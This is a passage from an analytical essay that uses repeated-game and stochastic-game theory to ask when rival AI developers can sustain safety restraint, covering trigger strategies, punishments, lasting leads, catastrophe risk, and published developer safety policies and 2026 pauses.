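Developers could do something similar. Suppose everyone knows that being hasty alone will pay 60 in period 20. The firms can plan to be hasty together in that period and careful again in period 21. In period 19, following this plan is worth

10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 100 = 96.4,

compared with 69 for deviating, so they stay careful until then. Without a planned exception, a trigger strategy that treats any haste as a breach would end restraint for good in period 20, and restraint would unravel from there. For prices, such an exception costs the firms one period's profit. For safety, it could be a poor bargain, because the most tempting model to rush might also be the most dangerous.

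Expected downturns also weaken restraint. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model of a regular business cycle, collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is high but about to fall, because retaliation would come during the downturn, when there is less profit to take away. If AI firms expected an investment boom to end soon, their restraint would be most fragile just before the boom ended.

### A lead that rivals can't take away

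A temptation can also be large because its rewards last. Suppose that a developer that is hasty alone has a probability w of winning a lead that pays it 15 in every later period, whatever its rival does. If it fails to win the lead, the rival punishes it as before and it earns 6 in every later period. Deviating is then worth

15 + [15w + 6(1 − w)] × δ/(1 − δ).

Staying careful is still worth 10/(1 − δ). It pays at least as much as deviating when 9δ(1 − w) ≥ 5, so

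δ* = 5/(9(1 − w)).

The patience threshold is the original 5/9 when w = 0, and it rises to 0.69 at w = 0.2, 0.93 at w = 0.4 and 1 at w = 4/9. No degree of patience is enough when w is 4/9 or higher, because a deviator then expects at least 10 in each later period, as much as it would get from mutual care.

Above that point, the more a firm values the future, the more it gains in total from deviating. With w = 0.6, the net gain from deviating is 6.4 at δ = 0.5 and 17.6 at δ = 0.9. The folk theorem's usual lesson, that patient firms can cooperate, fails here because patient firms also care more about winning.

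A payoff of 15 per period is a modest prize, equal to what a hasty firm earns in a single good period. If the lead is worth L per period instead, the threshold becomes

δ* = 5/(9 − w(L − 6)),

and restraint is impossible once w reaches 4/(L − 6).

| Lead pays per period | δ* if w = 1% | δ* if w = 10% | Restraint impossible from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.56 | 0.62 | w = 44% |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.76 | w = 17% |
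| 100 | 0.62 | None | w = 4.3% |
| 1,000 | None | None | w = 0.4% |

If a developer thinks winning the AI race would earn it a hundred times what it earns under mutual care, it must be almost certain that a single deviation can't win the race to keep restraining itself. Restraint fails even if the developer is wrong and has overestimated the prize or its chance of winning.

Ivaldi and colleagues also conclude that innovation hinders collusion, but through a different mechanism. In their model, one of two firms makes a drastic innovation with probability ρ in each period and drives the other out of the market. Each firm is equally likely to be the innovator. The critical discount factor rises from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − ρ)), or 0.625 if ρ = 0.2. A firm that undercuts its rival has the same chance of innovating as one that doesn't, so the value of the innovation cancels out of the comparison. Innovation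 weakens collusion only because it may end the firms' relationship.

Their conclusion is reassuring for competition authorities, who have less reason to worry about collusion in innovative markets, but discouraging for AI safety. The case of the lasting lead is worse. If skipping tests or training faster makes a firm more likely to achieve the breakthrough, the value of the breakthrough no longer cancels out, and a very large prize can lead firms to abandon restraint even when the chance of winning it is small.

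### Folk theorems for games that change

Economists have extended the folk theorem to stochastic games, in which each period has a "state" that affects payoffs. For AI developers, the state could be which firm leads and by how much. The firms' actions and chance together determine the next state. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved a result that also covers ordinary repeated games, which have only one state.

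The theorem requires that the players' long-run prospects don't depend on the state in which the game starts. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) extends it, under the same condition, to players who see only noisy public signals of one another's actions. The condition matters because the threat of punishment must still work after a deviation. In an ordinary repeated game it does, because a player's minimax payoff is the same after every history. In a stochastic game, that payoff can depend on the state, which a deviation can change.

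If the lead keeps changing hands, this difficulty disappears for patient firms. The current leader may do well for a few periods, but they hardly affect its average payoff over a very long future. A firm that deviates and gets ahead will eventually fall back to a position where its rivals can punish it.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, use a condition called irreducibility to guarantee this. It requires that, whatever any one player does, the others can act so that the game has some chance of eventually reaching every state from every other. They cite a model by Besanko and colleagues in which a firm builds up know-how by making sales and can lose it through "organizational forgetting". Leads in that model can be large, but they can also erode.

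A permanent lead violates irreducibility. Once A has it, A earns 15 per period whatever B does, so B can no longer threaten to push A's payoff down to 6. An irreversible disaster also violates the condition, because no later reward or punishment can bring the firms back to the earlier state. Game theorists use the term "absorbing state" for a state that the game can never leave.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto explain why no folk theorem could cover every game with an absorbing state. Any one-shot game can be written as the first period of a stochastic game that then moves to an absorbing state. If the players' actions in that state don't affect their payoffs, they will play the first period as they would play the one-shot game. A theorem that guaranteed cooperative equilibria in every such game would therefore imply that one exists in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is impossible because each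 player always does better by defecting.

Games with absorbing states can still have cooperative equilibria. If a lasting lead is worth 15 and δ = 0.9, the formula shows that restraint holds as long as w is below about 38 percent. But the folk theorem's general guarantee no longer applies, so whether restraint can last depends on the size of the prize and the chance of winning it.

Faster responses raise δ, as patience does, but the two aren't interchangeable when the state can change, because responding monthly instead of yearly doesn't make a technological lead wear off sooner. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) shortened the periods while holding fixed the firms' yearly discounting and the yearly rate at which the state changes. They still obtained a folk theorem, but they had to redefine which payoffs are feasible because a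 firm's current position continues to matter. For AI developers, this means fast responses can't fully make up for leads that last for years.

### A race with a finishing line

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, included the prize in a model of AI development. Two developers race to complete W rounds of work. Each round brings a benefit b from intermediate products, which the developers share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize B. A safe developer bears a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids this cost and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. It earns nothing in a round if others discover its conduct, which happens with a fixed probability. A developer that is unsafe throughout also has a probability pᵣ of a setback that wipes out all its gains.

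The model has three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. The conditional strategy is a milder version of the grim strategy. The simulated developers belong to a population of 100, play in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies have been doing better, rather than calculating their best replies.

The simulations use a prize of B = 10,000 and a per-round benefit from intermediate products of b = 4, with c = 1 and s = 1.5. When W = 100, supremacy is near and the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the intermediate products. Han and colleagues call this the early regime. When W is a million, supremacy is distant and the prize barely matters, since it is worth only 0.01 per round. With pᵣ = 0.6, unsafe developers take over when supremacy is near, while safe and conditional developers take over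 when it is distant.

The near case comes down to two inequalities. When the prize dwarfs everything else, two safe developers each get B/(2W) per round, and two unsafe ones each expect (1 − pᵣ)sB/(2W). Both therefore do better by being safe if

pᵣ > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33 percent for s = 1.5. But a lone unsafe developer expects (1 − pᵣ)sB/W, and its safe rival gets almost nothing. Safety spreads through the population only if it does better than haste against a rival equally likely to be either type. That requires

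pᵣ > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 78 percent. If the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would all be better off safe but end up unsafe.

Adding the conditional strategy doesn't move these boundaries. A conditional developer stays safe in the first round and falls behind an unsafe rival. From the second round on, both move at the same speed, so the unsafe developer still finishes first and takes all of B. This is a lasting lead with w = 1, apart from the risk of a setback. When supremacy is distant, retaliation lowers an unsafe rival's payoff in a very large number of rounds, and the prize is too small to compensate.

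The favourable result for the distant case depends partly on which strategies the model includes. If everyone knows W, backward induction would suggest being safe for most of the race and unsafe near the finish, but the model includes no such strategy. Han and colleagues also argue that policymakers should encourage risk-taking when supremacy is distant and the risk is low, because it raises average payoffs. This recommendation counts only the developers' payoffs and leaves out harm to everyone else.

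The results also depend on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe conduct was much less common on these networks than in a population where everyone competes with everyone, whether supremacy was near or distant.

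### How long do AI leads last?

The developers' example gives a rough idea of how long a lead can last before restraint fails. At δ = 0.9, staying careful is worth 100 and an ordinary deviation is worth 69, a difference of 31. Now suppose that deviating is certain to win a lead, but the rival eventually catches up. Each period in front after the first gives the deviator 15 instead of 6. Four such periods add about 28 to the value of deviating and five add about 33, so restraint holds if the lead lasts four periods beyond the first, but not if it lasts five. If a period is half a year, the longest lead compatible with restraint is about two and a half years in total. If the lead gives the deviator 30 per period after the first, restraint holds for only one further period.

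Grandhi reported in 2026 that models age quickly and that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones, which suggests that leads in AI products are shorter than that. But the reporting doesn't measure how often the leading firm changes, since a company can stay ahead by replacing its own models.

Counting how often the leading firm changes would be more direct. The count is useful even if all the firms are racing when it is made, because rivals would also race after a deviation. If they usually catch up within a year, a lone deviator can't expect to lead for long enough to make deviating worthwhile, unless the lead is extremely profitable while it lasts.

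Past catch-up rates may be a poor guide if AI systems take over much of AI research, because a firm with better models could then do better research and build still better models. Anthropic's reported plan to "close the loop" suggests that at least one leading developer expects research automation to decide the contest.

A lead could become decisive this way even if its length in time stays the same. Suppose one developer stays exactly six months ahead of another. If the capability of their models doubles every year, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every two months, the leader's are eight times as capable. The follower still reaches each level six months later, but by then the leader may have used its advantage to win most customers or reserve the computing capacity its rival needs. A shortage of computing capacity could make a lead last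 even without faster research.

Followers can still narrow the lead by learning from published research, using the leader's products, and hiring its employees. The leader's research could also slow down if the leader runs short of computing power for experiments. AI-driven research makes leads last only if the advantage it gives the leader grows faster than followers can copy it.

That question can affect developers before they settle it. If they all expect research automation to make the contest winnable on a known date, and expect everyone to rush once it does, restraint unravels backward from that date as it would from a known last period. If the date is uncertain, restraint can hold until it arrives. Suppose the winnable phase begins with probability h in each period, and earlier haste gives no advantage in it. Restraint then requires (1 − h)δ ≥ 5/9, so at δ = 0.9 it can hold with h as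 high as 38 percent. But a developer that has been cutting corners would probably enter that phase ahead of the others. Haste today then gives it some chance of a lasting lead, so a larger prize makes restraint harder to sustain long before anyone can win it.

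## Which threats make restraint worth keeping?

The grim strategy punishes a deviator far more than it needs to. At δ = 0.9, it costs the deviator and the injured firm 36 each in future profits to deter a deviation that gains only 5. Both would be better off planning a shorter punishment, as long as it still cost the deviator more than the deviation gained and the injured firm would want to carry it out after a deviation.

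### The shortest punishment that works

Suppose a deviation leads to N periods of mutual haste, after which both firms are careful again. The deviator then loses

4(δ + δ² + … + δᴺ).

At δ = 0.9, a firm that breaks restraint loses 3.6 from one period of mutual haste, which is less than the 5 it gained. It loses 3.6 + 3.24 = 6.84 from two periods, so two is the shortest adequate punishment. The firms are willing to carry it out because haste is the best reply to haste in both periods. If the payoff to being hasty alone were 20 instead of 15, the punishment would have to last four periods. Less patient firms also need longer punishments. At δ = 0.65, they need three periods even when that payoff is 15.

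Tit-for-tat, the copying strategy used by the conditional developers in Han and colleagues' race, looks milder still. A firm that deviates and then immediately returns to being careful earns 2 in the next period instead of 10. Discounted to today, that loss of 8 is worth 7.2, which is enough to deter the firm from deviating.

Under tit-for-tat, the injured firm would rather not retaliate. If A deviates once and both firms then copy each other's last move, they take turns being hasty. For B, this is worth about 88 from the next period on, while overlooking the deviation is worth 100. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium at any discount factor.

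In papers from 1986 and 1988, the economist Dilip Abreu studied the harshest punishments that firms would still be willing to carry out. In his best-known version, the firms go through a short, severe punishment and then return to cooperation. They will accept even a punishment they hate, because cooperation resumes only after they complete it. If either firm refuses, the punishment starts again.

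Mutual haste is the harshest punishment in the careful/hasty game, so a harsher threat requires another action. Suppose the firms can also sell their models so far below cost that each loses 5 in that period, while a firm that refuses to take part sells nothing and earns 0. After a deviation, both wage this price war for one period. The deviator gets −5 instead of 10, a loss worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 today. Once the price war is due, taking part is worth −5 + 90 = 85. Refusing earns 0 and delays the price war by a period, so it is worth only 0.9 × 85 = 76.5. Both firms therefore take part, and the critical discount factor falls from 5/9 to 1/3. They can also keep their safety precautions during the price war, although they will have less money to pay for them.

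Ivaldi and colleagues cite temporary price wars in an American railroad cartel of the 1880s, which Robert Porter studied. They also describe a European court case about shipping companies that allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one company. Aiming retaliation at a single firm matters more when there are several rivals, because a general price war also hurts the firms that cooperated.

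### Why firms might forgive each other

These threats weaken if the firms can talk after a deviation. Suppose A deviates and then suggests that they both forget it. From the next period on, haste forever is worth 60 to each firm and a fresh start is worth 100, so they agree. But if A expects B to forgive it, deviating is worth 15 + 90 = 105 to A and staying careful is worth only 100. Shorter punishments have the same problem, because both firms would rather start fresh than go through two periods of haste, which is worth 92.4 to each, or the price war, which is worth 85.

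Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it only requires that no firm can gain by departing from the plan on its own. In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a stricter test that compares an equilibrium's continuations, meaning what it prescribes after each possible history. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation gives every player more than another does. The grim strategy fails this test, because it gives each firm 6 after a deviation and 10 otherwise.

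Farrell and Maskin also showed when two sufficiently patient players can sustain payoffs v₁ and v₂ under this test. It is enough that, for each player i, there is a pair of actions for punishing i such that

- i's best reply to the other player's action pays i less than vᵢ, and
- the pair of actions pays the other player j at least vⱼ.

In the developers' game, B can punish A by being hasty for one period while A is careful. A could get at most 6 by resisting, which is less than 10, and B gets 15, which is more than 10.

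A firm that deviates does penance by being careful alone for one period, after which both firms are careful again. If it refuses, it owes the same penance next period. If A deviates and δ = 0.9, accepting the penance is worth 2 + 90 = 92 to A, while refusing once is worth 6 + 0.9 × 92 = 88.8. B gets 15 + 90 = 105 from the penance and 100 from forgiving A, so B insists on the penance.

| Punishment | Cost to deviator at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ that works | Injured firm prefers it to forgiving? |
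| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haste forever | 36 | 0.56 | No |
| Two periods of haste | 6.84 | 0.72 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 7.2 | None | No |
| One-period price war | 13.5 | 0.33 | No |
| One period of penance | 7.2 | 0.63 | Yes |

B insists on penance because it lets B, the firm that kept its precautions, drop them for a period and move faster. That raises the risk of an accident for B and everyone else. If the added risk harms B more than the haste benefits it, B's threat to impose penance is not credible.

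A could offer B compensation in place of the penance. B would accept anything worth more than 5, and A would offer up to 8. As long as what A offers is worth more than about 5.6, deviating is still unprofitable. The compensation could be money, computing time or access to a model. B still backs its demand with the threat of haste, but neither firm has to be hasty if A compensates B.

### Threats that leave precautions in place

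A firm can also punish while staying careful, for example by cutting a deviator off from shared research. But the deviator can then keep getting a payoff of 15 by being hasty alone.

Suppose shared research is worth k per period to each developer, and a deviator loses access permanently. At δ = 0.9, the deviator loses 9k in total, which outweighs the gain from a single lapse if k is above 0.56. But a deviator that has already lost access may as well stay hasty, gaining 5 in every period against a careful rival, worth 50 in total. Deterring that requires k to be above 5.56, more than half of what a firm earns under mutual care. I doubt many joint research projects between competitors are worth that much, so withholding research probably works better alongside other threats than alone.

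The kind of research the firms withhold also matters. Cutting a reckless developer off from safety research would make its models more dangerous, while cutting it off from cheaper training methods would only hurt its profits. If both firms had been sharing research, the punisher would also lose by stopping, and both would be tempted to resume.

Customers and employees can punish a deviator without its rivals doing anything. If a known deviator loses business worth 1 in every period of the mutual haste that follows, its per-period payoff falls from 6 to 5, and δ* falls from 0.56 to 0.50. Its rivals may gain what it loses, so they have little reason to forgive it. For example, a company that has just hired a deviator's disillusioned engineers will want to keep them. Employees are also better placed than customers to notice a skipped test.

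### A reward for staying out of the race

Firms can also use shared technology as a reward. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing towards a transformative AI system. Both gain knowledge through research, but one starts ahead. Each discovery brings an immediate benefit and has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause failures that harm both states.

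In the deal they study, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both permanently return to racing.

Cash payments would not work as well as sharing technology. If the leader paid over time, it could stop once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten the leader, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

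When everyday AI advances earn little, a laggard far enough behind will stay out of the race, with or without a deal. When they earn a moderate amount, a deal may work only if the gap between the two firms is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the leader must be two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. If everyday advances earn too much, no gap allows a deal, which is a worry for companies whose current models already earn large revenues.

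Higher stakes can help here, unlike when the lead is lasting. The deal guarantees that the leader gets the breakthrough first, so a larger prize gives it more reason to buy off a rival that might still catch up.

Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. They credit the treaty only in part, because protection by nuclear-armed allies also mattered. Some critics think civilian assistance helped weapons technology spread.

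The deal only partly helps AI safety. It reduces the number of developers taking risks, but the leader, which is closest to the dangerous breakthrough, keeps developing AI. The model also leaves out spending on safety, although Stafford and Trager expect that a leader with no active rival would feel less pressure to cut corners.

### Links to other business

Developers may also deal with each other outside the safety contest, and could threaten to end those dealings. In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied firms that meet in several markets, and found that the extra contact doesn't help if the firms and markets are identical and costs per unit are constant. A firm that expects punishment in every market will cheat in every market at once, so the gains from cheating grow along with the losses.

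Contact in a second area can help sustain restraint when the future profits at stake there exceed the gain from deviating. At δ = 0.5, restraint on safety fails because deviating gains a firm 5 now and costs it only 4 in future profits. Suppose the same two firms also run a joint data centre, and breaking that agreement would gain a firm 2 once and cost it 4 in future profits. If breaking either agreement ends both, a deviator gains at most 5 + 2 = 7, by breaking both at once, and loses 4 + 4 = 8, so both agreements hold. Linking two copies of the safety game would not help, because a deviator would gain 10 and lose only 8, so both agreements would fail.

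AI developers have such links. Anthropic, for example, rents computing capacity from SpaceX's AI arm, which builds competing models. The supplier could in principle threaten to end the arrangement if Anthropic neglected safety. But it would lose Anthropic's fees, so the threat would be hard to believe unless other customers wanted the capacity. Linking agreements is also risky, because a dispute about a skipped test could end a useful partnership.

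### Do developers' safety policies contain threats?

Developers have published a few commitments that depend on what their rivals do. They somewhat resemble trigger strategies, but most would do a rival very little harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's approach to AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced this version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It also promised to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

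The clause is a weak threat because the response is optional and mild. Suppose the adjustment cut a hasty rival's payoff from 15 to 12 per period. The rival would still earn more than the 10 it gets from mutual care, so it would deviate no matter how patient it was. The limits on OpenAI's response are good for safety, but they weaken the threat. The clause mainly protects OpenAI from being the only careful firm, which would earn 2. That might make OpenAI more willing to adopt precautions, but it doesn't give a rival much reason to keep its own. The public acknowledgement could hurt the rival more than the adjustment would, if customers noticed.

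The clause may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 framework and used it to classify the company's newest model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause if the required protections weren't ready in time. Because the promise didn't depend on rivals' conduct, it gave them no extra reason to be careful. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments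 made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose work on AI research dramatically accelerates progress.

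| Commitment | Event | Response | Does it deter a rival? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: adjusting requirements | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, within limits | Barely |
| Anthropic: in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Anthropic delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead | No, since a rival that catches up loses nothing |
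| Anthropic: careful competitors | Strong evidence shows that all competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction, and delays if necessary | Perhaps, since a rival that drops its precautions cancels the commitment |
| Anthropic: better methods | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay | No, though it could spread cheap precautions |

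Only the commitment about careful competitors comes close to a working trigger strategy. A trigger strategy would keep Anthropic careful until it saw a deviation, but this commitment binds it only once it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. If that evidence is never good enough, the commitment never starts, so the threat of losing it can't deter a rival from deviating. One careless competitor would also cancel it for all the others.

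Anthropic could cancel the commitment and still be careful. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and added in the July policy that it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment requires it. I think that is better for safety than a promise to race. But a rival has less to lose by cutting corners if it expects Anthropic to stay careful anyway.

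Both companies have since slowed down for reasons that don't depend on these clauses. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the company's September pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it increasingly had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards.

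Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the company was doing this to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay went further than Mowshowitz's reading of the company's stock market filing, which was that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

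Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival that kept racing could therefore gain significant ground. It would also have no particular reason to expect punishment, because Amodei tied any extension to Anthropic's own safety progress.

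## How does a disaster that would ruin every firm change the conditions?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without threatening to punish anyone. A firm has a selfish reason to slow down if it believes rushing could destroy it along with its rivals. The careful/hasty game omits this reason, because two hasty firms can keep earning 6 each for as long as the contest lasts.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models such a disaster. Two profit-maximizing firms choose how fast to develop AI, and if either gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk an event that would end their profits for good.

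### A frontier and a safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. Capability is safe up to a threshold set by safety knowledge, which rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A racing firm therefore gains capability faster than the threshold rises, while a firm that develops at speed g, called pacing, gains it at the same rate.

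Disaster can't happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a rate λ, the hazard, which may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing models are still too capable for the available safety knowledge.

Until a disaster happens, firm i's profit at each moment is

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are its own and its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit from advancing together. They discount future profits at rate r, which has to exceed α − β or racing without disaster would be worth an infinite amount.

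In the racing profile, both firms race forever whatever happens. The pacing profile has more parts:

- Tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then pace along it.
- If they are tied slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are tied far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead chooses the most profitable moment to stop and wait for its rival, and may choose never to.

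In both profiles, a firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, not on who broke a promise earlier. Game theorists call an equilibrium in such strategies Markov perfect.

Fudenberg and Koh compare hazards that rise in different ways by defining the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. If racing is worth V per unit of current profit, the effective hazard is 1/V − (r − α + β). It is also a weighted average of the hazards a racing firm would pass through, with more weight on the dates that contribute more to the firm's expected discounted profit.

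Their main theorem divides the possibilities into three ranges.

| Effective hazard | Racing profile an equilibrium? | Pacing profile an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

### A worked case

If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and the hazard is constant above the threshold, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

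A profit that starts at 1, grows at rate k and faces a hazard λ of ending is worth 1/(r + λ − k). Two tied firms that pace along the threshold face no hazard, and their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each. If both race, their profits grow at 1 but they face the hazard, so racing is worth 1/(2 + λ) to each.

These rates look very large because they are per unit of the model's time. If one unit is 30 years, the firms discount at 10 percent a year, and their profits grow by about 3.3 percent a year when both race and 1.7 percent when both pace. The cutoffs are then hazard rates of about 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year.

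The same formula gives the payoffs when one firm races forever and the other paces forever. The lone racer determines the frontier, so both firms face the hazard.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race against a pacing rival | Pace against a racing rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

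If the firms chose between these two speeds only once, each row would be a different game. At a hazard of 0.3, the game is Deadlock, because both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. At 0.9, it is a prisoner's dilemma. At 1.2, it is a stag hunt, because pacing is now the best reply to a rival that paces.

Firms in the model can change speed at any time. This matters most in the last row, where it gives two racing firms a way to stop racing. If they had to choose once and for all, they would be stuck, because a firm that switched to pacing while its rival kept racing would lower its payoff from 0.31 to 0.24.

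### Why the cutoffs lie where they do

Pacing avoids danger, but when both firms slow from 1 to g, their profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β). This lost growth is the lower cutoff. If the hazard is smaller, racing is worth more than pacing for both firms.

Neither firm can then persuade or force the other to pace permanently. A firm that races forever from a tie gets at least the mutual racing payoff, whatever its rival does. The rival can't push the frontier any higher because it can't go faster than speed 1, and if it goes slower, the racing firm's profits improve. At a hazard of 0.3, each firm can secure 0.43 by racing, so it won't accept the 0.40 from permanent pacing.

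The upper cutoff comes from the case where a firm leads a rival that never stops racing. If the leader slows to g, it alone loses growth, at rate (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not it slows, so the cutoff doesn't depend on β. By slowing, the leader avoids the hazard until the rival catches up.

In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's current profit, and pacing until the rival draws level and then racing is worth 0.3396, so the leader races if it expects the race to resume. If it expects both firms to pace once they are level, pacing is worth about 0.370 and it paces. At a constant hazard of 1.2, pacing until the rival draws level is worth about 0.322 even if the race then resumes, compared with 0.313 for racing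 at once, so the leader gains from pacing whatever it expects its rival to do.

Two racing firms can escape the race when the hazard is high. If one firm slows down from a tie, nobody is safer at first, because its rival is still pushing the frontier up. But the rival is now ahead and can remove the danger by slowing down too, which it wants to do when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh use the same reasoning to put a ceiling on the probability of disaster in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided r > α and g > 1/2. The ceiling exists because a firm can always pause, and its rival's wish to survive then gives it some protection.

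### The result closest to the folk theorem

Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the whole history, including trigger strategies. This result covers a wide range of profit functions, as long as a firm's own progress raises its profit at a proportional rate of at least α and its rival's progress never helps it. It also requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, however far the frontier gets ahead of safety. Under those conditions:

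> Permanent joint pacing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if and only if, at every point along the pacing path, each firm's payoff from joint pacing is at least its payoff from mutual racing.

The grim strategy enforces it, with racing forever as the punishment.

Friedman's theorem uses the same comparison but also requires patient players. Here the rival sees a deviation and responds instantly, so the deviator has no time to earn extra profit and players need no minimum level of patience. A delay in noticing would restore the temporary gain.

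A firm may be willing to carry out its threat to race forever even though racing might destroy it. If its rival is racing, falling one unit of capability behind where racing would have taken it lowers the logarithm of the firm's profit by at least α. Racing moves the frontier away from the threshold at speed 1 − g, so being one unit lower delays each level of danger by at most 1/(1 − g) units of time. With a hazard of at most λ, this delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at most λ/(1 − g). The firm keeps racing if that reduction is no larger than the loss in log profit, which is the case when λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

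In the worked case, a firm that falls one unit behind loses 2. When the hazard is 0.9, falling behind reduces its losses from disaster by at most 1.8, so the threat to race is credible. When the hazard is 1.2, the reduction could be as large as 2.4, and a firm that found itself ahead would rather slow down than carry out the threat.

The model has no equivalent of the price war that lowered the critical discount factor in the careful/hasty game. Mutual racing already gives each firm its lowest possible equilibrium payoff, because each can guarantee itself at least that much by racing.

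### Restraint without punishment

When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the firms pace out of self-preservation and don't need a threat. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm earns more by pacing (0.40) than by racing (0.37), even if it knows its rival will pace forever whatever it does. At 0.9, a firm would earn 0.42 by racing against such a rival, so it paces only if it expects its rival to speed up in response.

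Even at 0.9, that response needn't be a punishment. Under the pacing profile, a firm that falls behind races because catching up is profitable, and a leader with a small lead waits for it to catch up before both pace again. Unlike the grim strategy, this profile doesn't depend on firms refusing to forgive each other.

But a large lead can end restraint. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is less than about 0.29, at which point it earns about 2.4 times as much as the rival. With a larger lead, it races forever. If the hazard is 1.2, the leader waits however far ahead it is.

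Self-preservation also weakens once safety has fallen too far behind. Tied firms above the threshold must pause and forgo growth while their existing models remain dangerous. At a hazard of 0.9, they will do this only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or a little under four years on the 30-year scale. At 1.2, the limit is between five and six years. If catching up would take longer, they race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started on the threshold. Firms that expect to exercise restraint later, once the danger is obvious, could therefore find that restraint is no longer in their interest.

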